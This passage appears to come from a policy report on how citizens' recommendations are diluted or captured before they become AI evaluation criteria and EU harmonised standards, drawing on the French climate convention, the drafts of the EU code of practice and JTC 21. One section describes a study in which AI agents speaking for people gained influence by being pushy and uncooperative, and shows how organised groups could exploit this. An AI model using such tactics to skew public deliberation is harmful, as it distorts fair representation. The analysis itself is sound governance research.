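Some disputes need a single answer for everyone. Suppose the panel splits evenly on whether the assistant should alert the police when a user describes a plan to hurt somebody. Reporting two scores would not settle the question, and people planning violence would choose the profile that doesn't alert the police. The question involves privacy, policing and legal liability, so it belongs with a legislature, whose members can be voted out. The panel's vote counts and the arguments from both sides would be more useful to legislators than a compromise sentence that hides the split.

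A legislature may take years to address the question, or may never address it. Until it does, whether the assistant calls the police depends on how its developer set it up. An evaluator can at least report what the assistant does and leave that behaviour out of the score.

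## How public input is diluted or captured

Almost every step between a panel's recommendation and a test changes what the panel asked for, including the decision to leave a disputed behaviour out of the score. Many of these changes are improvements. In the health example, the evaluator decided that "professional" includes pharmacists, which made the recommendation easier to apply without weakening it. Other changes do weaken a recommendation, sometimes because somebody with a stake in the result asked for them.

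### Refinement, dilution and capture

Public input is diluted when it is lost or weakened on its way to a criterion, whether or not anyone intends it. A process is captured when an organised interest, such as a company, a ministry or a campaign group, steers it so that the result serves that interest. Refinement makes a recommendation more precise, lawful or workable while keeping its intended meaning.

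| | Would participants recognise the change as theirs? | Did anyone record a reason? | Who gained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | Yes | Yes, and participants can check it | Mainly the people who rely on the test |
| Dilution | No, or only partly | Sometimes | Possibly nobody |
| Capture | Usually not | Sometimes, but it may be a pretext | An organised interest that influenced the change |

If the health rubric loses the rule that a referral must fit the urgency of the problem, an assistant could pass by telling a man with chest pain to "see a professional". The loss is dilution if the evaluator dropped the rule because the markers kept disagreeing about it, and capture if she dropped it because the assistant's maker threatened to withdraw access to the model. The rubric would be identical in both cases, so finding out which had happened requires a record of who asked for the change and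 why.

Participants' approval does not rule out capture, because an interested party may have steered them towards what they approved. The Swiss assembly recommended funding institutions like EPFL, which organised the assembly. This raises the possibility of steering but does not prove it. Developers gain from almost any weakening of a test, even an accidental one, so their gain alone is not evidence that they caused it.

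### Eight points of loss

The first losses of public input come before anyone makes a recommendation, when organisers frame the question, choose the experts and decide how long each one speaks. When the Swiss organisers asked the authorities and the community for proposals, they received none about how a model should answer. *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* (Courant, 2021) reports that a representative of the ecology ministry had 50 minutes to address the whole assembly, while a think tank that favours degrowth, meaning a deliberately smaller economy, had five.

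Summarising can also dilute public input. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, imagines 10,000 comments on a transit plan, 200 of them about its effects on one immigrant neighbourhood. An AI summary might fold those 200 into a general "community impact" category or leave them out. In another of his examples, people disagree about whether to fund rural clinics or urban hospitals, but the summary reports broad agreement on "expanding healthcare infrastructure". Weinberg warns that neither participants nor organisers could easily spot such mistakes, because nobody has time to reread thousands of responses.

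Evaluators then select what they can test. Samiksha's single-reply test, for example, left out the health organisations' wish for a chatbot that starts by asking for details. Evaluators can also keep a recommendation's name but measure something easier. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), a draft of the EU's voluntary rulebook for makers of large models, included such a measure. One proposed indicator for a company's safety policy was the percentage of commitments for which it had written procedures. The target was 100%, which a company could reach even if the procedures were bad.

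Reweighting can dilute public input without changing its wording. Amsterdam's benchmark, for example, gave a few advisers' priorities more influence than those of the 429 chatbot users.

Public input is also diluted when requirements lack numerical thresholds, because they are then hard to fail. The second draft of the EU code proposed indicators such as giving independent testers access to a released model within 30 days of a request. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all such indicators.

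Finally, an institution can run a good test and ignore the result. The second draft let companies disagree with their external assessors, as long as they noted the disagreement in a report due only when the model went on the market.

Small losses at each step can remove most of the public's recommendations, even if no single loss looks serious. If each of the eight steps dropped one in ten of the recommendations that reached it, only about 43 of every 100 would survive.

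### The French Citizens' Convention for Climate

The best-documented case of dilution comes from climate policy. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 French people chosen by lot met for seven sessions to find ways of cutting greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. They produced 149 proposals.

President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass the citizens' proposals on "without filter" to a referendum, to parliament or directly into regulations. People disagreed about what this meant. Courant writes that the promise covered all the proposals. Thierry Pech, who had co-chaired the body that ran the event, and Pisani-Ferry limit it to the most fully worked-out ones in *Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat* (2020). The citizens themselves, in a statement by the Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat, took it to mean that nobody would reword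 or adapt their text.

In June 2020 Macron rejected three proposals: a tax on dividends, a lower motorway speed limit and a change to the preamble of the constitution. Accounts differ on what he promised for the other 146, which matters because a government could discuss proposals without implementing them. An opposition member quoted in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de la convention citoyenne pour le climat* spoke of a readiness to discuss them "without filter". The environmental news site Natura Sciences reported a commitment to pass them on, and the IEA's *Citizen’s Climate Convention in France* describes a commitment to implement them.

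Ministers then negotiated with lobbyists, other interested parties and the citizens. Two researchers' counts of what came out look very different.

| Count | Adopted as proposed | Adopted in modified form | Not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courant, June 2021 | 10% | 37% | 53% |
| Averchenkova and colleagues, 2025 | 20% | 51% | 29% (the remainder) |

Timing explains part of the gap. Courant counted what the government had put into its climate bill or ordered directly by mid-2021, before parliament passed the law that August. *Policy Impact of the French Citizens' Convention for the Climate* (Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith, 2025) covers the longer-term effects.

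The other reason is that somebody has to decide how much of a proposal must survive before it counts as implemented. Réseau Action Climat's *Récapitulatif des 12 mesures de la Convention Citoyenne pour le Climat*, by a network of environmental groups, lists 12 measures that the government considered partly or fully implemented but that were missing from the 2021 budget bill, where the network thought they belonged. One was a proposal to promote compostable packaging. In its comment, the government pointed to €80 million to help local councils deal with organic waste. This funding is related to packaging, but a member who had argued for the proposal might not recognise it as what they had proposed.

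By the 2025 figures, 71% of the recommendations led to some policy, but 80% did not become policy in the form the citizens proposed, so the same count can be reported as a success or a failure. The percentages also give every proposal equal weight, though Courant notes that some of the boldest, including a ban on advertising polluting products, were missing from the bill.

The citizens' plan to make "ecocide" (severe destruction of the environment) a crime shows how the three questions work. The government created a lesser offence instead. Members rated this 2.7 out of 10 at their final session in February 2021, so they clearly did not see it as their proposal. A source at the ministry told Natura Sciences that the government had been open about the disagreement, so the proposal was diluted openly. Companies at risk of prosecution presumably benefited, but that doesn't prove capture, because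 it doesn't show that they obtained the change.

Participants' recognition can be a hard standard to apply, however. According to Courant, tables of about five people drafted the measures, and most members voted on measures they had not examined in their own discussions. If the five or so people who drafted a measure accept a change to it and the other 145 members don't, or the reverse, it is unclear whose view should count.

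Averchenkova and colleagues found that the government preferred recommendations for incentives to those for regulation, which suggests that it picked what suited its existing approach. It also responded better to detailed recommendations than to vague ones. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a panel to write precise criteria, although the detailed proposals may also have been better in other ways. Some of the recommendations were new to the political debate, so the convention did more than give the government a list of options to choose from.

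An explanation was hard to get. In May 2021 Paula Forteza, a member of parliament, submitted a written question about the promise on behalf of a citizen. The Assemblée nationale's *Reprise « sans filtre » des propositions de la CCC* (2021) shows that the question was renewed in January 2022 and withdrawn that June, when the parliamentary term ended.

### Four versions of the EU's code of practice

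The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and stricter ones on companies whose models pose "systemic" risks, meaning harm on a very large scale. The Act's code of practice describes how to comply until technical standards are ready. According to *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), nearly 1,000 participants took part in drafting the code. They came from industry, universities and civil society and were not chosen by lot, so the case shows how drafters handle outside input, but not how they would treat a citizens' panel. It is especially useful because the independent experts who chaired the drafting published each version.

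| Version | Risks to fundamental rights | External evaluation before release |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Large-scale discrimination is one of six systemic risks | Companies must ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" |
| Second draft | Large-scale illegal discrimination stays on the main list; privacy, surveillance and child abuse images are "additional risks for consideration" | Required if a company can't show that its model adds no risk beyond those already on the EU market, or lacks the expertise to test it |
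| Third draft, March 2025 | Rights risks are on a separate list that companies may choose from | Still required in some cases |
| Final code, July 2025 | Companies must consider rights risks and decide whether they are systemic | Required, with two exemptions |

For the first draft, the table relies on a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins and on The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*. (Torchio and Goodger write that the second draft made large-scale discrimination optional, but its text keeps illegal discrimination on the main list.)

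In the second draft, the chairs are unusually open about who asked for what. In boxes headed "Explanation of changes", they report that companies objected to strict rules on external assessment. The companies argued that few established assessors existed, that assessment might be unnecessary and onerous, and that it could become a system of prior approval. Other participants wanted mandatory testing. The chairs then set out the conditions under which a company needs an external assessor. The box about the list of risks is less helpful because it doesn't explain why most rights risks belonged in the second category.

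In the third draft, the chairs did give a reason, saying that other laws were better suited to dealing with these risks. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that existing laws don't cover the rights risks from general-purpose models. The 5Rights Foundation protested in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that protections against child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images had become voluntary. The human rights group WITNESS (2025) pointed out that companies had to consult stakeholders only "where possible and relevant".

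A joint letter published by CDT (2025) pointed out that external assessors would examine only the risks that a company had itself identified. Together, two seemingly moderate changes would therefore allow a company to leave discrimination off its list and undergo an external evaluation that did not test for it.

Companies thought the third draft still went too far. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry-side submission in the German parliament's lobby register, called for external assessment to be optional. It also proposed moving harmful manipulation to an optional list, because manipulation depends heavily on the product built around a model and is hard to measure in the model alone. Industry was not united, though. *EU AI Act*, from Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, criticised the choice of systemic risks.

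The Commission said that independent experts had written the code and revised it in response to feedback. In its announcement of the third draft, the European Commission (2025) offered dedicated workshops to model providers and national representatives, and said that the chairs planned to invite civil society to additional ones. Torchio and Goodger cite a report by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access to meetings. They also report complaints from working-group experts that the process became much less transparent around the time of the third draft. Even so, they judge that the Commission mostly managed the drafting skilfully.

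The final text of the code reversed some of the losses. According to ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights. External evaluation also became the default. The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company can avoid it only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. The second draft had allowed comparison with any model already on the EU market, even one that didn't comply.

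Harmful manipulation remained one of four risks that the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats as systemic for every signatory. Discrimination is not among the four, so a company can still conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of discrimination. The IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* quotes Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, as saying that he and his colleagues had secured important rights provisions but that providers "obtained important concessions". The group WITNESS complains in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* that private interests took priority over civil society's requests.

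The third draft's treatment of rights risks counts as dilution under the first question, since the groups that had argued for these protections rejected it. Companies asked for a weaker rule on external evaluation and got part of what they wanted in the second draft. They had influence, but it is hard to call the whole code captured when its final version kept two provisions that the industry submission opposed. The evidence that companies had better access is stronger than the evidence that their access changed particular clauses.

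### When AI agents speak for people

AI could let organised groups gain influence without meeting anyone, whereas lobbyists have to persuade officials. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that represent individual people. Each agent interviews a person and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other agents. After each round, a separate AI agent redrafts the group's policy. With such agents, people could contribute to many more decisions than they have time for.

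In the first 1,000 simulated discussions, the agents wrote policies on groups of AI agents that work together, and they agreed at the earliest possible moment every time. To create disagreement, the researchers had them divide a budget among four priorities. For privacy, the priorities were consent for using personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and personal ownership of data.

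The main experiment had 5,947 simulated deliberations, in which language models also played the people. The researchers measured influence by how closely the group's final budget matched what each simulated person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If someone wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

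The researchers randomly varied the agents' instructions and circumstances. Agents had more influence when told to write longer messages or be less cooperative, and when they spoke later. Stating preferences in numbers also increased their influence, though less if they exaggerated those preferences. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those based on Mistral Large the least. Telling an agent to use structured logic instead of personal stories made no clear difference.

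This makes the process easy to capture. A trade association or campaign group could send its members a paragraph to paste into their agents' instructions, telling the agents to write 100 words every time, refuse to concede, and ask for exact figures. People who didn't know this tactic would send agreeable agents that wrote short messages, and would lose influence to those who used it. The process would still look fair because each person would have one agent and each agent would send one message per round. If people used their own agents, their influence might also depend on which model they could afford.

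The simulated people probably don't match any real population, and dividing a budget is much simpler than writing criteria. The researchers also ran an experiment with 746 real participants, but they told the agents in it to be honest and keep their messages shorter, so it didn't test whether people would exploit these advantages.

Participants gave an average satisfaction score of 6.1 out of 10 when a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone, 6.9 when AI agents represented them, and 7.6 when they took part themselves in a discussion with four AI agents. One participant felt that their agent had been "steamrolled", and 80% were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation. Participants with less cooperative agents liked being represented more, relative to speaking for themselves, than those with more cooperative agents did. Users may therefore choose pushy agents even if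 nobody organises them to do so.

### Why some filtering is necessary

An institution that passed on every recommendation unchanged would sometimes have to break the law. If a panel wanted the health assistant to tell a user's family about any serious symptom, for example, an evaluator who rewarded this would be rewarding breaches of medical confidentiality. Other recommendations contradict each other. In the EU process, some participants demanded mandatory external testing and others wanted it to be voluntary, so no text could have satisfied everyone. Evaluators also have to narrow a phrase like "Swiss values" before they can score it.

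Elected politicians also have a legitimate role. IDDRI, a French research institute for sustainable development, argued that the climate convention had left the government and parliament a large part in responding to its recommendations. It also thought that holding referendums on only the most controversial proposals would have made the package less coherent.

Citizens can accept a good deal of rewriting if someone asks them. Lawyers turned the French proposals into 95 draft legal texts, and the members who reviewed these rejected five. (Rejection took at least 15 votes, and only 68 members took part, so some of the other 90 may have had opponents too.)

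These arguments justify some kinds of filtering better than others. If a lawyer says that a recommendation is illegal, other lawyers can check. Someone has to resolve contradictions, but often the panel can do it. Claims that something can't be measured deserve more suspicion, especially when they come from the company whose model would be tested. The industry submission was right that manipulation depends on the product, but DeliberationBench measured how conversations with six models shifted people's political opinions, so evaluators can test at least part of the problem. They can mark the rest as "not yet tested" and keep it on the list.

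## Public input in the standards behind AI certification

The chairs who drafted the EU's code of practice published every version, so outsiders could compare them and see what had been removed. The committee that writes the technical standards for the AI Act keeps its working documents confidential. These standards cover "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or grade pupils.

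The Act is vague about what these systems must achieve. For example, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable". Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* pointed out in January 2025 that this leaves open how much risk is acceptable and how much bias a system can have. A citizens' panel could help answer both questions, but the EU has left them to a standards committee.

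### How a harmonised standard is made

EU product laws have worked this way since 1985. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission explains that the laws contain only "essential requirements" and leave the technical details to standards. A law might require that toys not catch fire easily, and a standard would specify which flame to hold to the toy and for how long.

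The process starts with a request from the Commission. In May 2023 it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten aspects of AI, including risk management, transparency and human oversight. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France. The Commission amended its request in 2025, after the AI Act had become law.

In 2021 the two organisations set up a joint committee, JTC 21, whose working groups write the drafts. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a draft often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. A company that already has an internal policy on bias can submit it, and everyone else then has to argue for changes to that text. Each national body has a "mirror committee" that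 agrees on the country's position.

When a draft is ready, CEN and CENELEC hold a public enquiry. Normally the experts then review the comments and revise the text, and the national bodies vote on the final version. The Commission checks the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. The standard has no legal effect until that reference is published.

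EU law also gives a special role in the process to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. They receive EU money and can argue for changes, but they can't vote.

| Step | Who may speak or comment | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The four funded organisations, which the Commission consults | The Commission; CEN and CENELEC then accept or decline |
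| Drafting | Experts appointed by national bodies, the four organisations, Commission observers | The working group, by consensus |
| National position | Members of the national body, who usually pay a fee | The mirror committee, by consensus |
| Public enquiry | Anyone, through a national body | National bodies |
| Comment resolution | The committee's experts | The committee |
| Formal vote | National bodies | National bodies |
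| Assessment | Commission officials and the Commission's research centre | The Commission |
| Citation | Parliament and member states, which may object afterwards | The Commission, which can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation |

The Commission's checklist for the assessment requires that a standard's text leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests be reproducible. An evaluator would want similar qualities in a citizens' recommendation. In February 2025, about a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the drafts, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead, though in early 2026 it had no plans to do so.

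Companies want a citation because it brings a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a company following the cited standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may prove compliance in some other way, but it must then work out for itself what "acceptable" means. In practice there may be no other way, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*.

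Suppose a standard allowed a hiring system to shortlist women up to 5 percentage points less often than equally qualified men. A company that measured a gap of 4 points would be presumed to meet that part of the AI Act, even if a citizens' panel had asked for a limit of 1 point. Corporate Europe Observatory notes that companies carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most high-risk systems. The company could therefore put the CE mark, the EU's sign of compliance, on its product without outside inspection.

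### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of the committee's members, and their code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about each other. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, therefore searched LinkedIn for variations of "JTC21". It added people named as participants in other members' posts or on conference pages, and ended up with 143 names.

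Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks and 13 (9%) from civil society. The researchers couldn't confirm every membership, although several insiders thought the list looked accurate.

They also missed many experts. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) gives the number registered as more than 200. If it was exactly 200, the share from companies and consultancies would fall to 39% if all 57 missing experts came from outside industry, and rise to about 68% if they all came from industry. Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to think that some groups advertise their membership more than others, but a consultant may win clients by mentioning a seat on the committee, and a civil servant has no such incentive.

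In that January 2025 response, the Commission agreed that industry had a majority. A year later it told the Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. That figure came from a survey that JTC 21's task group on inclusiveness launched in March 2025.

The two findings may be compatible. Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with industry, while the survey may have counted some of them as independents. Without the consultants, companies account for only 38% of the 143 names. The Commission doesn't explain how the survey classified consultants or how many experts answered it, and the results are on an internal platform closed to the public. Even a full list of names and employers wouldn't fully resolve the difference, because consultants don't have to declare publicly whom they represent.

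Head counts can also mislead because few members do most of the drafting. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people keep track of the drafts and at most five write them. A multinational can join the national body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries support the same point, then realising they all had the same line manager.

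These accounts are mostly anonymous, so they are hard to check. But some national bodies publish lists of their members. On the British AI committee, two of 89 members came from civil society, and on the Dutch one, 30 of 52 came from industry. Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, though they must present the position their national committee agreed on.

In its defence, the Commission says that standards are highly technical and that companies are their main users. It also rejects the conflict-of-interest rules it applies to its own expert groups, because they would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider. These are good reasons to include engineers, but weaker reasons to let them decide how large a gap between men and women is acceptable. These reasons also don't justify secrecy, since the committee could publish its members' employers without excluding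 anyone. On disclosure, the Commission says only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model, which includes selling standards.

### What consumer and union groups have gained

Efforts to widen participation began before the AI Act became law. In January 2023 Small Business Standards and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), two of the four funded organisations, started the inclusiveness task group. It meets monthly, with a chair from ETUC and a co-chair from ANEC, which represents consumers. Besides the survey, it produces a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

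ANEC has experts in all the working groups, and its AI and Consumers Task Force first met in April 2025. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. This gives it considerable influence for an organisation without a vote, but it represents businesses, even though they are small.

Money is still a problem. The Commission gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000 to cover all their work on standards, not just AI. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that attending meetings and consolidating feedback is a full-time job. Another participant, from a non-profit, needed nine months just to get access to the documents.

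Evidence that these groups changed the wording of a standard is much harder to find. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights, but neither its investigation nor the Commission's reply identifies a clause that a consumer or union group added or changed. Such clauses may well exist, but the groups can't report them while the work is under way, even in their own newsletter. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers who want details to their national standards body.

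The best-documented dispute over a text was about ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. According to an expert on both the European and the international committee, large American technology companies pushed for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Others objected that it didn't fit the Act. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year before JTC 21 agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary.

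Corporate Europe Observatory doesn't credit any one group with this result. But the opponents had a strong argument, because the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that didn't match the law. A consumer group that can point to the text of a law needs fewer allies than one relying on persuasion.

### Six late drafts

The Commission wanted the standards in 2025, but by that autumn several were far behind. In October the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also decided to skip the formal vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well. They aimed to have the standards ready by the end of 2026.

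There were reasonable arguments for hurrying. Companies need time to adapt before the high-risk duties apply, and small ones can't easily afford lawyers to interpret the Act. Delay doesn't necessarily help the public either. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies welcomed delay because they preferred to settle matters at international level, where civil society is even weaker.

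But the shortcut makes it harder for the public to influence the text. If the enquiry is positive and there is no formal vote, JTC 21 will deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. Suppose a consumer group points out during the enquiry that a bias test ignores disabled applicants, and the committee agrees. The first version could still include the faulty test, and if the Commission cited that version, companies could rely on it until the committee finished a revision.

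The drafting group raises a similar concern, because the people who were already active are likely to be those whose employers could pay for their time. CEN and CENELEC reply that they consulted the four funded organisations about the decision, that the working groups will see each draft for final comments, and that the enquiry remains open to everyone. These safeguards help prevent bad drafting, but they do less for someone who comments in time and still has to wait for the second edition.

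### The complaint to the European Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory had already taken its objections to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. In its July 2025 complaint (2025/1974/MIK), it asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the committee's minutes and working documents, and it called for a better balance of interests. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, so the Ombudsman's inquiry examined how the Commission supervised them.

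The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry that September with 13 questions. One was about the Commission's statement to Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or how the two bodies produced them. She found this hard to reconcile with rulings by the EU's Court of Justice that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that the Commission must monitor their development in detail.

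In its reply, the Commission accepted that it had a central role before, during and after the drafting. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, and it required CEN and CENELEC to report every six months, including on how they had involved small businesses and societal groups. But it maintained that it couldn't interfere with the technical content.

The Commission also defended keeping drafts and minutes confidential. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public interest required the disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law. The Commission argued that the ruling covers only standards cited in the EU's Official Journal, because drafts and minutes aren't law yet, and that releasing drafts and minutes would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. It added that it had no list of the experts' employers, since the internal platform shows only which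 national body appointed each expert.

On this reasoning, people gain the right to read a standard when it becomes hardest to change. The public enquiry partly makes up for this by letting them see the draft. But it doesn't show who proposed a clause or what the committee rejected, so they can't tell an honest compromise from a favour to one company.

In the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter sent on 30 April, Anjinho wrote that the Commission had clarified its supervision but that important questions about transparency remained. The court had not decided whether the public interest extended to minutes and lists of participants. She asked for a meeting about what the Commission could legally require of the standards bodies.

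On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration by the European Commission. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) gives her reasons: the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, it reviews the substance of standards before approving them, and it was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, and made suggestions.

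Two days later, the European Ombudsman published the announcement under the headline *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She found that the Commission had done nothing wrong, but did not accept that the existing level of openness was good enough. Her suggestions aren't binding, and the finding concerns the Commission's supervision, so it doesn't settle whether companies dominate JTC 21.

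### EN 18286 and the new deadlines

When the Commission replied to the Ombudsman in February 2026, it had not cited any harmonised standard for the AI Act. The first candidate was EN 18286, on quality management systems. CEN and CENELEC were about to launch its public enquiry in autumn 2025, and the Official Journal reportedly cited it in October 2026. If so, providers of high-risk systems who follow the standard are presumed to conform with the parts of Article 17 it covers. That article requires them to have a quality management system.

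Companies also have more time than they expected, because the EU has postponed the high-risk duties, which were originally due to start applying in August 2026. The delay is part of a package simplifying the Act. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Council, which represents member states, gave the package its final approval in June. The Commission's original proposal set latest start dates of December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

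The delay weakens the case for the shortcut, which the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted when the duties were less than a year away. JTC 21 could now use some of the extra months to deal with enquiry comments before the remaining standards come out. Companies would object that they need those months to prepare, and many of them do need the time.

### What a management-system certificate shows

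EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems, meaning the way an organisation assigns responsibilities, writes down procedures, checks that people follow them and corrects mistakes. To certify such a system, an auditor reads documents and records and interviews staff.

Suppose the maker of the invented health assistant requires it to handle 80% of emergencies correctly before each release. Staff run the test, record a score of 82%, and a manager signs the form. An auditor could find no fault with this process, even though the assistant gets nearly one emergency in five wrong. A citizens' panel that wanted 99% would learn very little from the certificate. A careless company with no written procedures might have a safer model, though nobody should assume that it does.

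JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards bodies tend to focus on processes rather than outcomes, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. Shrishak gave the example of bias in training data. A standard may require a certain number of steps to detect and reduce it, but a company can complete every step while the harm remains.

The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was also unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because it treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risks to people's health, safety and rights. For example, if a hiring system rejects qualified women, a company might consider its own risk small because the women probably won't discover the bias and sue, even though the system is just as unfair to them.

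A standard that defines risk as the AI Act does can correct this, but it still won't show how a particular model behaves. Amsterdam's benchmark for language models, by contrast, grades models on their answers.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | Amsterdam's benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| What the assessor examines | An organisation's procedures and records | A model's answers to fixed prompts, plus cost, energy use and openness about training data |
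| What a good result shows | The organisation manages AI in the way the standard requires | The model did well on those prompts |
| What it can miss | Bad behaviour that the procedures allow | Behaviour that the prompts don't cover, later changes to the model, and misuse by staff |
| Result | A certificate | A level from 1 to 5 on each quality dimension |
| How outsiders can influence it | Through a national standards body | No formal route; the city consulted its own staff and advisers |

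GPT-5 scored 0.14 for honesty in Amsterdam's tests, a result that an audit of the developer's procedures might never have revealed. But Amsterdam's scores apply only to the versions it tested, and they don't oblige anyone to investigate when a civil servant reports a false answer. A management standard can require such an investigation. A standard could combine the two approaches by requiring a company to reach a specified pass mark on a specified behavioural test before each release.

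In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements for the product to requirements for the company that makes it. A quality management standard doesn't fit that preference well, but the AI Act requires one.

### Where a citizens' recommendation could enter

Suppose a citizens' panel recommends that "AI that sorts job applications should treat equally qualified people alike". The recommendation could reach a harmonised standard through the Commission's request, a national committee, a comment during the public enquiry, or an annex of test criteria.

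The request is the earliest opportunity for public input and probably the most powerful. The Commission could require the standard on bias to include a test of equal treatment, with separate results for each group of applicants. It later checks standards against the request, so the committee couldn't leave the test out unnoticed. But the Commission has issued only two requests for high-risk AI standards since 2023, so a panel that reports a month after one may wait years for the next.

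There is also a good argument for settling such matters before a standards body gets involved. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, wants to keep decisions such as how to define ethical values or fundamental rights out of standardisation. Its *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) also proposes a special check that new product laws don't delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. On this view, the panel's answer on how much unequal treatment to allow belongs in the law or the request, and the committee should only work out how to measure unequal treatment.

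Members of a national committee can influence the draft while it is still easy to change. Individuals can ask to join, but a panel of forty people chosen by lot can't attend meetings for three years. The panel could appoint one or two of its members to follow the draft, or ask a consumer group to do so, if someone pays for the work. It could also submit the same proposal in several countries, as multinationals do.

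Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, but a comment needs to be specific. An editor can agree with the panel's sentence and still change nothing. A comment would be more effective if it named the clause and supplied replacement wording, such as "The provider shall test the system with 500 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex." A technically trained helper could draft this in a day, and the panel could then confirm that it matches what they meant. Under the shortcut of October 2025, even a change that the committee accepts might have to wait for the next version.

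The annex could express the panel's judgement as a limit on the gap between the shares of men and women shortlisted. If the system shortlisted 240 of the 500 men (48%) and 215 of the 500 women (43%), the gap would be 5 percentage points. The system would fail under a limit of 2 points but pass under a limit of 6. The panel could choose the limit after statisticians had explained how often chance alone would produce such a gap. The annex's wording also matters, because only requirements help to give a presumption of conformity. If the annex states the limit with "should" instead of "shall", a company could ignore it and still claim to follow the standard.

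So far these are only possibilities. Neither the Commission nor CEN and CENELEC mention citizens' panels in their accounts of how they involve the public in JTC 21's work. But the rules may soon change, because in October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one governing European standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed its publication on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which works on openness in technology. EUbusiness (2026) reports in *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* that the proposals are meant to make standard-setting faster and give smaller companies more representation. While the regulation is still a proposal, Parliament and the member states could amend it to require standards committees to publish their members' employers and to answer recommendations from citizens' panels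 in writing.

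## Government testing of AI models and where public criteria could enter

Companies apply harmonised standards to their own models and often check compliance themselves. Some government bodies test models themselves before release, so a citizens' criterion could be added to one of their tests without spending years in a standards committee. However, these bodies mostly look for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, while the Swiss and British panels talked mostly about jobs, education and fair treatment.

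### The main testing regimes

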